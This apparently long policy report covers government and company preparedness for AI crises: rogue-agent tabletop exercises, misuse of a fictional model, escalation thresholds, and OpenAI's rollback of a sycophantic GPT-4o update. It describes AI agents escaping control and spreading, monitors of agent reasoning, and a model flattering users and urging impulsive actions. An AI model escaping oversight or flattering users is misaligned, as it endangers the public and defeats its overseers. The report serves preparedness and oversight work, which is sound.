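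The timing makes this decision harder because there are no deaths to confirm the threat. An official who demands that a company shut down its best model may be acting on a false report and may do great damage to the company, but one who waits may lose the last chance to deal with the problem inside one building. The timing also makes the decision easier because officials can question and inspect an identifiable lab, whereas the players in Robot Insurgency faced agents that had already spread worldwide.

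Officials would still need some way to check what the lab told them. The same need arose in another RAND exercise, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year and a US company claims to have built it already. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on that exercise. Girven lists credible technical verification and better ways of working with AI labs among the themes of the exercise's six runs.

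The institute published few details of how its own simulation went, omitting the number of participants and the teams' decisions. One attendee, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and doubted that anyone could write one comprehensive enough. The players in Robot Insurgency also felt the lack of a plan, but they wanted the government to write one. Huang's doubt is more persuasive about a single plan for every scenario than about a list of first steps that suit many scenarios, like the no-regret measures.

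Later research by the Institute for Security and Technology deals with how officials might get a clearer warning. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) sets out indicators of a developing loss of control; Tkeshelashvili had also co-hosted the simulation. The report grades severity up to level 5, at which control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures no longer work. According to the report, a gradual loss of control is more likely than an instantaneous one. The institute's *Q&A* on the report argues for systematic monitoring instead of a rushed intervention in a dramatic crisis.

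If they are right, Robot Insurgency starts very late. Its players first hear of the problem close to level 5, after any months when a monitoring team might have caught it. The institute is not confident that anyone would catch it. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argued in December that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept up with AI's capabilities.

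### Choosing what to switch off

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, the players wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect infrastructure before the attack reached it, but they could not say which machines or infrastructure. They also doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown.

To carry out a targeted shutdown, officials have to know which cyber-physical systems are in use, which share the weakness the attackers are exploiting, who operates them, how to stop them, and what will fail when they stop. The government has little of this information. Network owners and operators have most of it, and the government would depend on them even to find out what the AI was doing. Many robots also come from abroad, so officials would have to deal with foreign manufacturers.

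The players had no better list, so they turned to the Department of Homeland Security's categories of critical infrastructure. These cover whole sectors of the economy, such as energy and financial services, so they can help a minister decide what matters but not which specific facilities, such as pumping stations, to disconnect right away.

If officials cannot identify the dangerous systems, they have to choose between shutting down far too much and leaving some of the threat in place. The players recognised this and asked for a plan that would avoid catastrophic effects on residents. A cloud company asked to suspend a model would face the same problem on a smaller scale, because it knows which customers use the model but often doesn't know whether a customer is running a homework app or a hospital's admissions system.

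Some players suggested building shutdown switches into products. They thought the switches might have to be physical, because attackers who control a machine's software could disable a switch that relies on it. Players in two exercises that included backcasting also raised concerns about security and civil rights. These concerns are serious because an attacker who learned to operate millions of switches could cause the disruption they are meant to stop, and a government could misuse them against its own citizens. The players did not settle on a mechanism for the switches or for coordinating with the companies.

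### Fighting the agents and restoring services

Once the players learned that AI agents were responsible, every group wanted to attack them but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible after the agents had spread so far.

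A month later, Vermeer, who co-wrote the report, examined the extreme end of that range in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). The paper considered a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue system. None offered a reliable solution, according to a summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). This strengthens the players' conclusion that most of the useful work has to come before the crisis.

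They identified several things that the government would need to have ready:

- **Expert analysis.** The government should be able to study an unfamiliar AI model quickly, ideally by capturing a copy. Players were unsure whether to build this ability inside government or to arrange rapid help from AI companies.
- **Backups.** All four groups expected the agents to have damaged critical infrastructure, perhaps beyond easy recovery, and wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care.
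- **Secure communications.** Players in one exercise pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications.
- **Rules of engagement.** Players wanted principles for dealing with an autonomous opponent in cyberspace, and a better understanding of what might motivate it, since it would not talk to them.
- **AI for defence.** In every run, at least some players wanted a plan to keep developing defensive AI during an attack.

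The point about communications, which one group raised, deserves more attention. Every group's response relied on coordinating with companies and foreign governments, but most groups didn't ask whether their communications would work. An organiser could easily test this assumption by telling the players halfway through that the agents are reading their messages.

The list also contains a conflict, because defensive AI needs data centres and the players wanted to isolate data centres that might host the agents. Officials would have to keep some of them running and be confident that those were free of the agents.

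None of the capabilities or playbooks in the report covers confirming that the agents are gone. This is a significant gap, because backups are only useful on clean systems, and in Gruetzemacher's framework responders remove the threat before they lift containment. The omission may be due to the exercise's format, because the second turn ends while the players are still deciding how to fight back, before anyone has to declare the crisis over.

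### What to tell other governments and the public

In the second turn, all four groups considered international cooperation vital, including with China. They wanted a private channel to Beijing on uncontrolled AI in place before any crisis. In a situation like the first turn's, a US official who first called Beijing during the attack, while colleagues were debating whether China had launched it, would have little chance of being believed. If the two governments had already discussed what such an incident would look like, exchanging evidence might even speed up attribution.

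Two groups of players discussed how to deal with the public. In the first turn, they concentrated on preventing panic. In the second, some players argued for something like civil defence, in which citizens might destroy potentially dangerous machines. Others answered that vigilantes might wreck equipment needed to end the crisis and make the damage worse. They agreed only that the government would need a clear message.

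The players' fear of panic may reflect their own assumptions more than how the public would behave. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) criticises thirty years of cybersecurity scenarios for treating catastrophe as inevitable and assuming that the public will panic. His immediate concern is planning by AI companies, but the criticism also applies to Robot Insurgency. Nobody in the exercise represented the public, so the players had no way to test their assumption. Officials who planned around it might withhold instructions that people could have followed sensibly, such as to stop using a particular kind of vehicle.

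Sometimes officials learn of a danger before it has hurt anyone and must decide whether to disclose it. RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, which it ran six times, is relevant to this decision. Warning the companies that run power and water systems lets them prepare, but each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Without a warning, the companies may leave vulnerable equipment connected. In Robot Insurgency, the deaths had already made the attack public, so the players mainly had to decide when to admit that no human controlled it.

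### What four runs can support

Smith and colleagues describe their report as an "initial view". They say that the list of capabilities reflects only what came up in these sessions. They plan to judge which policies are best only after running a scenario enough times. So the report can support the conclusion, for example, that experienced officials did not know how they would carry out a targeted shutdown, but not that shutdown switches are the best investment.

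RAND also reports making small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between sessions to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible when the aim is to collect ideas, but the four groups did not face exactly the same problem, so differences between them could come from the changes as well as from the players.

RAND staff selected the key issues after watching the sessions and reviewing the notes, and they inferred some of the capabilities from what players seemed to need. Another team might have drawn up a different list from the same discussions. This is less of a concern for the findings that appeared in all four runs, especially the players' inability to identify what to shut down.

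The further runs RAND plans would produce stronger evidence. In one version, players could analyse and attribute the attack quickly. Another would assume earlier investment in protecting infrastructure. Players might also receive finished playbooks to criticise. Comparing groups with and without rapid attribution would be particularly useful. If groups that knew the attacker on the first day still could not name the systems to disconnect, the lack of an inventory would be the more urgent problem, and better attribution would only make officials face that problem sooner.

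## Exercises with German, Dutch and French officials on a misused national AI model

RAND Europe developed an exercise with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. They ran it three times, with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and RAND published the findings in July 2026. In the scenario, criminals are misusing an AI model, and the government knows its developer well because the state has funded it. This looks like an easier problem than the one in Robot Insurgency, where players faced AI agents that nobody controlled.

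In each session, fifteen to twenty officials played members of a cabinet in the same two-turn Day After format as Robot Insurgency. All of them were senior policymakers, whereas most Robot Insurgency players were analysts, so these sessions are better evidence of what European governments would find difficult. The same issues dominated in all three countries.

### FlowGPT and its open-weight rival

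In the first turn, criminals use a fictional frontier model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor's open-weight model appears with equivalent capabilities and few safety constraints. The government can still pressure FlowGPT's developer, but that has no effect on the rival model.

Such a rival is plausible. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. In reality, an open model would probably take some months to match a new frontier model, and a government could use that time to prepare.

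The table applies the containment steps described earlier to both models. FlowGPT is assumed to be closed because it is contrasted with an open-weight rival.

| Step | FlowGPT | Open-weight rival |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend criminals' accounts | Yes | Only where they use a copy that a company hosts |
| Throttle use | Yes | Only on hosted copies |
| Disable a capability | Yes | No: users can remove filters or retrain the model |
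| Roll back to an earlier version | Yes | No: users keep the version they have |
| Suspend access for everyone | Yes | No: websites can remove the files, but existing copies still work |
| Stop the running model | Yes | Partly: cloud companies can stop the large deployments they identify |
| Secure the weights | Yes, unless someone has already stolen them | No |

FlowGPT's developer can still take all these steps in turn 2, but the steps achieve less because criminals can switch models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals use FlowGPT to attempt 1,000 attacks a day and one in ten succeeds. If they have no good alternative, suspending FlowGPT could prevent nearly all of the 100 daily break-ins. If four fifths of the criminals switch to the rival model once it is available, suspending FlowGPT prevents only 20. Better security that halved the success rate would prevent 50 in either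 turn.

Suspending FlowGPT would also take it away from companies that use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of open models, proposes measuring how often a provider's controls block legitimate defensive work and how long defenders wait for an exception. Defenders could switch to the rival too, but a hospital would need time to set it up. In turn 2, a government might therefore do better to restrict FlowGPT to vetted customers than to shut it down.

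Every "yes" in the FlowGPT column is also an assumption. Officials can decide to order a suspension, but their discussion can't show whether the developer is able to carry it out. For example, its staff might be unable to distinguish a criminal's requests from a security researcher's. Inviting them to the exercise would reveal some of these problems, but the government would still be relying on the company's own account unless it ran a drill to measure what the developer can do.

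### When attacks become a national crisis

The officials had not agreed in advance on an escalation threshold, the point at which an incident counts as a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. A crisis is hard to recognize in this scenario because criminals already attack companies every day. FlowGPT increases the number and pace of attacks, but no single event marks the start of a crisis.

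Participants wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. Whether that would help depends on how the thresholds work. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of escalation criteria to ten incidents, most of them real, to see which they would catch. They also examined existing rules, such as California's law on frontier models, SB 53, which sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If criminals used FlowGPT for 400 separate attacks that each did $5 million of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold.

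The European Union's rules on computer failures in finance, known as DORA, avoid this problem by requiring firms to add together related incidents with the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues included a similar step in their criteria, which they applied on paper to Grok, a chatbot whose users created about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. No single image met the threshold for escalation, but together they did. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might judge the incidents differently, so they recommend testing the method in tabletop exercises.

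Even a threshold that adds incidents together could fail in turn 2 if it counts attacks by model. Suppose a government declares a crisis at 100 serious attacks a week linked to one model, and FlowGPT is linked to 120. If half the criminals move to the rival, each model is linked to 60 attacks and neither crosses the threshold, although the country is no safer. The government would do better to count all attacks that depend on the same ability, whichever model supplies it. Counting by model would also be difficult, because the use of open-weight models is hard to track, as Casper and colleagues point out, and victims may never learn which model an attacker ran.

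A threshold can also take effect before any harm occurs. Under international health rules, a country must report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. Gomez and colleagues propose treating three kinds of AI incident the same way, including the theft of a model's weights. A government could add the publication of an open model with dangerous cyber abilities, which also puts the weights beyond the developer's control. But if such models kept appearing, the trigger would always be active and officials would learn to ignore it. For continuous harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in rate or severity. That would suit the later stages of turn 2, though it requires a record of what is normal.

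*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that governments' existing thresholds are vague and that companies' thresholds usually aren't tied to specific threats. Governments also have to decide what to do when a threshold is crossed. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that states need to know well in advance who will act, and with what authority and resources. Otherwise, officials who agreed that FlowGPT had caused a crisis could still disagree about which ministry was in charge.

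A small pilot by Mengesha and colleagues also suggests that bringing the right people together may not be enough. They rated how useful different government capabilities would be in a range of AI crises. Mobilising institutions helped in many scenarios but was decisive in only 4 per cent. Containing a deployed model was decisive in 32 per cent, the highest share of any capability they rated. These figures are provisional because the team had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. If they hold up, crossing a threshold should trigger a power to restrict the model as well as a meeting of ministers. In turn 2, however, that power would cover only FlowGPT and hosted copies of the rival.

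### Acting against a company the state has funded

In the exercise, the state had publicly backed FlowGPT's developer. Restricting the model meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting the political and economic damage of acting against a strategic asset. Ministers in this position have a conflict of interest, because they must judge how dangerous the model is but have reasons to hope it is safe. They may wait for more evidence or accept a mild measure that the company prefers.

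The officials also thought public funding and procurement could give the government leverage to obtain more information from the developer. This is sensible, but the government has to secure that leverage before a crisis. Once attacks have begun, withdrawing funding would put the state's own investment at risk, so the developer may doubt that ministers would carry out a threat to do it. A funding contract could instead require the company to report misuse, give government testers access and suspend the model on request. Ministers could also let an official whose department did not fund the company decide whether to request a suspension.

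None of this would give the government leverage over the open-weight rival, whose developer never took its money. The conflict of interest would remain, and ministers would have a new reason to leave FlowGPT alone, because suspending it would damage a national company while criminals switched to the other model. The invented figures partly support this reasoning, but some criminals would not switch, since an attacker who uses FlowGPT through a website may lack the skill or hardware to run a large model privately. A government would need an estimate of how many would switch, preferably from someone other than FlowGPT's developer.

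A national champion might also publish its own weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the French company Mistral as a leading developer known for its open-weight models. If a government had funded such a model and criminals misused it, the problem of turn 2 would arise in turn 1. France has the most obvious reason of the three countries to rehearse this version. Licence terms would offer little protection, since the paper notes that Meta's models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban.

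A state that funds such a company has most influence before the model's weights are published. It could make its funding conditional on safety tests and hold back the weights if the model failed them. A less drastic condition would be that the developer remove the dangerous ability first, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports tests of removal methods on harmless abilities that stood in for dangerous ones. No method met all three requirements, which were to work on a finished model, withstand attempts to restore the ability, and leave other skills intact.

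### Judging the danger without relying on the developer

The officials had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT independently, so they relied on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased risk assessments. More generally, Gomez and colleagues write that developers are almost the only ones who can see the early signs of most kinds of AI incident, and that they have the least incentive to report them. Other organisations may see the harm without knowing that an AI model contributed to it.

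Participants proposed that governments build their own technical capacity to evaluate AI risks and set up structured channels for receiving information from developers. Britain already has a body that can do the testing. According to CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, the European Union has the legal authority but lacks an equivalent body that companies and security agencies would trust with sensitive models. If that is right, Germany, France and the Netherlands would have to borrow another country's evaluators or rely on the developer, much as the participants did.

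Independent testing would be at least as useful in turn 2, because evaluators can download an open model without permission. They can sometimes start before the weights are published. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that the model performed significantly below the latest frontier models on preliminary cyber tests. In the exercise, ministers could have learned from a finding like this that the rival was less dangerous than they feared. A worse result would have given them up to eleven days' warning.

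Testing the original model does not show everything criminals can do with it. Casper and colleagues note that people have already retrained open models specifically for malicious tasks, so evaluators would need to test versions without safeguards as well. Testing also doesn't reveal who is using the model. In turn 1, FlowGPT's developer could search its logs for the criminals' requests. No company has such logs for privately run copies of the rival, and a reporting duty on developers would produce very little information. The government would have to piece together evidence from victims, police and cloud companies.

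### Finding the systems most at risk

The governments in the exercise had no baseline assessment of how exposed their own systems and critical infrastructure were to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide which systems to protect first. Participants called for systematic reviews of cyberdefences. Their ideas for protecting vulnerable systems included restricting access to FlowGPT and simulating attacks on critical systems.

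Of the participants' proposals, a review or simulated attack remains the most useful in turn 2. Restricting FlowGPT loses much of its value once the rival model arrives, but these checks can still find weaknesses that attackers might exploit with any model. If officials knew that a water company was running outdated software, they could help it replace the software whether the attackers used FlowGPT, the rival or no AI at all.

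Attackers can exploit weaknesses quickly, so as well as listing them, a useful review would record how long each operator takes to install a fix and what it could disconnect in the meantime. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a test of the open model GLM 5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that a patch protects nobody until organisations have checked, rolled out and adopted it.

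Europe already practises for some of the consequences. On 10 and 11 June 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency ran an exercise with more than 5,000 participants, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026). In the scenario, attackers halted cargo in ports and stopped cross-border trains, and participants had to keep essential services going. A port that can load ships by hand is better prepared for either way the FlowGPT scenario could develop. But an exercise on this scale doesn't replace a survey of each operator's weaknesses.

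The officials also thought that a crisis would bring attention, money and political will for long-term improvements. That is probably true, but a review of a whole country's infrastructure could take months, so one that began during turn 1 would be unlikely to help anyone in turn 2.

### Agreeing with other countries

Because the models and the risks crossed borders, the officials needed help from other governments. Negotiations during the crisis were too slow, so the officials wanted international arrangements that they could activate quickly.

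In turn 1, these exercises would mainly help with victims and criminals abroad, since the government could deal with FlowGPT's developer at home. They would matter much more in turn 2, because the rival's developer, the websites that host its weights and the cloud companies that run it might all be in different countries. Governments that had already agreed on whom to contact and what evidence to supply could ask all of them to act within hours.

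Speed would still make little difference after thousands of people had downloaded the model. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says that if only a limited group had received the weights, authorities might stop them spreading further but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. An international arrangement would therefore be most valuable before publication. With Kimi K3, governments would have had up to eleven days to seek a delay if the tests had shown a serious danger. They would also have needed China's cooperation, which an agreement limited to allies would not provide.

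Another possibility is to agree on controls that operate after publication. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues that restricting access to models may undermine safety, lists several. For example, chips could prove what they are running, and cloud companies could be liable for hosting large deployments without such proof. These measures could restore some of the leverage that the players lost in turn 2. However, governments would have to introduce them long before the crisis, and they would not cover small copies on older chips.

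### Deciding whom to tell

The officials considered whether to share threat intelligence only within small groups of trusted countries or more broadly, including with potential adversaries. As in the Cyber Surprise scenario, wider sharing helps more people prepare but makes a leak more likely. Participants found that giving the most exposed organisations specific, practical information during the crisis was more useful than a broad warning or silence.

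A real warning from June 2026 illustrates the difference. Western intelligence agencies said publicly that the AI cyber threat was "months, not years" away (Euronews, *AI cyber threat is 'months, not years' away, Western intelligence agencies warn*, 2026). Lawfare reads a call to action from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as a sign that its members no longer think they can keep AI's offensive abilities out of malicious hands. Such a warning may persuade a company's directors to spend more on security, but a power company under attack needs to know which of its machines to disconnect.

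Targeted advice works in both turns if the government knows which organisations are most exposed. Knowing that again depends on the missing baseline. Secrecy is more useful in turn 1, when details of how criminals were using FlowGPT might inspire others to try the same thing before its developer could stop them. Once anyone can download the rival, keeping its abilities secret achieves less, and potential adversaries may be among its victims. Governments could then share their evaluations of the model widely, while telling only the affected operators about unrepaired weaknesses. Information about weaknesses needs more care because even a published repair can help an attacker, as the Firefox tests show.

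To share information beyond their usual allies, governments would need contacts in other countries. In July, Paris Peace Forum (2026) proposed a programme to map AI misuse across borders and bring in countries that existing arrangements leave out. It planned a first report and a series of briefings by November. That schedule is too slow to warn a hospital about an attack in progress, but officials who had worked together on the reports would at least know whom to call.

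## Rehearsals and rollbacks inside AI companies

The officials who played the FlowGPT scenario assumed that its developer could suspend the model on request, which only the developer can test. AI companies hold exercises but have published little about them. The best public evidence of how fast a developer can withdraw a model comes from a real mistake, OpenAI's release of an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

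### Planning for the political aftermath

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow an AI catastrophe. They expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts people off from financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It might begin when a swarm of AI agents escapes a company's internal tests, or when a criminal finds an unexpected use for a model already on the market. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

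An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company runs "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. This description fits a tabletop exercise, which would not show how quickly OpenAI could withdraw a model. Anthropic declined to comment.

According to Curi, the companies' planning is mostly about politics. The planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the November 2026 midterm elections, will try to shut down AI quickly but will struggle because many members of Congress know little about the technology, the economy depends heavily on building AI infrastructure, and anyone can already download open-weight models that could do harm. The companies are therefore hurrying to educate members of Congress. Their executives know that regulation cannot pass now, but they want to shape the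 laws that politicians will turn to after a first catastrophe.

Some of this is useful, because a legislator who understands that nobody can recall a downloaded model is less likely to rely on a shutdown order that wouldn't work. But the companies have a stake in the outcome, and each obstacle they list is also an argument for leaving them alone. Briefing Congress also doesn't shorten exposure time, since a company could be fully prepared for the hearings and still not know how to suspend its model on a reseller's machines.

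One of Curi's examples would make a good technical exercise. A hacker from China allegedly used AI tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code to help find places to sell it. Anthropic could block the account, but the hacker had already stolen the data with other companies' models. In a drill, Anthropic's staff could practise finding such a request in the logs, tracing any other accounts the hacker held, and warning the banks.

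### What companies promise in their policies

Developers' safety policies deal mainly with unreleased models. *Common Elements* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, lists "conditions for halting deployment plans" among the features these policies share. A company promises not to deploy a model if it shows dangerous capabilities before safeguards are ready. Holding back an unreleased model is much easier than withdrawing one in use, because no customer depends on it yet. Pausing training is easier for the same reason. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks in 2026. The pause did not interrupt any service.

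OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers released models. Under the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then assess whether the event is an AI safety incident, how severe it is and whom to notify, and response teams investigate and contain it. Afterwards OpenAI "may" hold a retrospective "if needed". The framework does not commit OpenAI to holding drills or publishing the findings of retrospectives, and it sets no target time for a rollback.

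Anthropic promised more in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* than it does now. It committed to write procedures for pausing training, for security incidents involving model weights, and for severe vulnerabilities in deployed models, including restricting access in emergencies that it could not handle any other way. It also committed to "run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios", but didn't say how often or whether it would publish the results. Finally, it promised to withdraw any model that it could not protect adequately and replace it with a less capable one, which amounts to a rollback.

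Neither commitment appears in the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, less than a month after a US government order had forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Anthropic probably removed them in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy, since its notes on later versions do not mention them. It justified the rewrite by arguing that the world could end up less safe if one company paused for safety while others carried on. That is a reason not to promise to withdraw a model regardless of what competitors do, but a weak reason to drop exercises, which take up some staff time but hardly slow a company down. Anthropic did not use the argument to justify dropping exercises.

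Anthropic may still hold exercises, since it presents the policy as a statement of its most central measures and handles legal obligations in separate documents, such as the Frontier Compliance Framework it published in December 2025. But outsiders have lost a way to check. About once a year, Anthropic pays an outside reviewer to assess whether it has kept the policy's main procedural commitments. Under the old version, the reviewer could have asked for proof that the exercises took place. Anthropic could still report the results of drills in the risk reports that the current version requires every three to six months, which discuss how well its safeguards work.

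*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of three companies' policies, reports that Google DeepMind draws up a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. If the safeguards seem insufficient, the company may pause deployment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades developers twice a year. In its July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, it reported that it could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. If none can, shutting down a model at three in the morning would require waking an executive. The duty team in O'Brien and colleagues' overnight scenario did not have to do this.

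The institute credited Meta with adding provisions on loss of control to its framework. It was much more critical of xAI, where it found no procedure linking a breached safety threshold to a decision about deployment. Without one, nobody would have to act even if staff established that a model had become too dangerous.

### What companies claim to have tested

The institute also sent the nine companies a survey. Five completed it, and xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In one question, the institute listed five elements of an emergency response and asked each company which it had in place.

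Z.ai, a Chinese developer, ticked all five items on the institute's list. Anthropic ticked none and referred the institute to its policies. The published results include no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta. OpenAI replied in its own words, and the table compares its reply with the list.

| Element in the survey | OpenAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Can roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours, and has tested this in the past 12 months | Can roll back worldwide, and did so with GPT-4o; gives no time | Yes |
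| Can quickly restrict capabilities worldwide, and has tested this in the past 12 months | Can restrict capabilities; mentions no test | Yes |
| Has held at least one full live drill in the past 12 months | Mentions none | Yes |
| Has a written plan with a trigger, a named commander and a round-the-clock duty roster | Has plans, escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations | Yes |
| Has 24-hour contacts with government agencies for particular risks | Mentions none | Yes |

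Z.ai makes the strongest claims with the least evidence. It gave no dates, times or documents, and it has not published a safety framework to check its answers against. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes an earlier survey in which Z.ai made the same claims. Z.ai also publishes the weights of its GLM models, so even a fully successful 12-hour rollback would reach only the copies on machines it controls. An auditor could test the claim fairly easily by asking for the records of the last rollback test, including its start and end times and the copies it covered.

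OpenAI's answer is vaguer, but part of it refers to a real event, the GPT-4o rollback. OpenAI said in the earlier survey that it had used its rollback mechanism "within the last year", and changed this to "last year" in the 2026 survey. By then, the rollback was more than 12 months old and no longer counted as a recent test under the institute's definition. The rollback had also taken about twice as long as the 12 hours in the survey.

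### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

OpenAI published its own account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The update made the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. Together the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

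The first warnings came before the release, when some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It chose to launch because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, and the process took around 24 hours. OpenAI announced the rollback late on Tuesday, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back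 ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

OpenAI gave dates but few times of day, so dividing the episode into the four tasks takes some guesswork. The estimates below assume that the release, the recognition of the problem and the start of the rollback each happened at noon.

| Task | Start | End | Approximate hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Thursday: release begins | Sunday: staff recognise the problem | 72 |
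| Decide | Sunday | Monday: rollback begins | 24 |
| Execute | Monday | Tuesday: rollback ends | 24 |
| Verify | Tuesday | Late Tuesday: OpenAI announces the rollback | Up to 12 |

On these assumptions, the rollback ended 120 hours after the release began. The true figure is between 96 and 144 hours, depending on what time the release began on Thursday and the rollback began on Monday. The verification time is the least certain, because OpenAI did not describe a separate check. It may have done most of the checking during the rollback.

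Detection took well over half of the time, even though this fault was unusually easy to see. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and VentureBeat described widespread complaints from users, AI experts and former executives. But the user ratings OpenAI collected were favorable, because many people enjoy flattery. An automatic limit based on such ratings, like the one in O'Brien and colleagues' overnight scenario, might never have triggered. A model that helped someone design a pathogen would be even harder to catch from feedback, since the only user who knew about it would have no reason to complain.

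The change to the system prompt was probably the most useful step in the response. OpenAI said the change reduced much of the harm. It came about three and a half days after the release began, and a day and a half before the rollback finished. OpenAI could act quickly because it did not have to replace the model. Changing the prompt works for a fault in tone, but it would be a weak defense against skilled attackers, who often find ways around a model's instructions.

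OpenAI said the full rollback took a day because it had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. In a worse emergency, it might have moved faster by accepting a short outage. A timed drill could test this more conclusively than a single rollback under moderate pressure.

The circumstances also favoured OpenAI. The previous version had been in service only days earlier, so the company's engineers knew it worked and users found it acceptable. The faulty update was in ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product, so the company could replace it without waiting for a reseller. The older version also lacked the worst of the problem. An older version is less likely to do so when the danger is an ability, such as helping people build weapons.

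OpenAI's May account works as an after-action report and came out only three days after the rollback ended. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, had called the first statement "relatively thin", but in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) he compared the longer account to a good post-mortem of a service outage. In the account, OpenAI openly admits that it overrode testers' doubts and describes in detail how it trains and releases updates.

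The response gets much less attention. OpenAI did not disclose who ordered the rollback, how many people had used the faulty version or what harm it had done them. It promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, test for sycophancy, add an opt-in trial phase and announce even small updates. These steps could prevent a repeat or reveal problems sooner, but they would not make the next rollback faster.

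OpenAI has since set a time limit for containing its own agents, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. For severe problems, OpenAI eventually wants the shutdown to happen without human involvement.

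Under the procedure, an unresolved doubt about an agent now leads to a pause. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI launched a GPT-4o update despite doubts and then watched it for two days. The time limit starts only once the monitor raises an alarm, and in October 2026 METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI has since widened that monitoring.

OpenAI would find this rule much harder to apply to a deployed model, because suspending ChatGPT by mistake would cut off hundreds of millions of people, while pausing an internal agent by mistake delays only some of its own staff. A 30-minute limit would be more realistic for a milder step, such as changing the system prompt or temporarily capping use, while staff investigated whether to do more.

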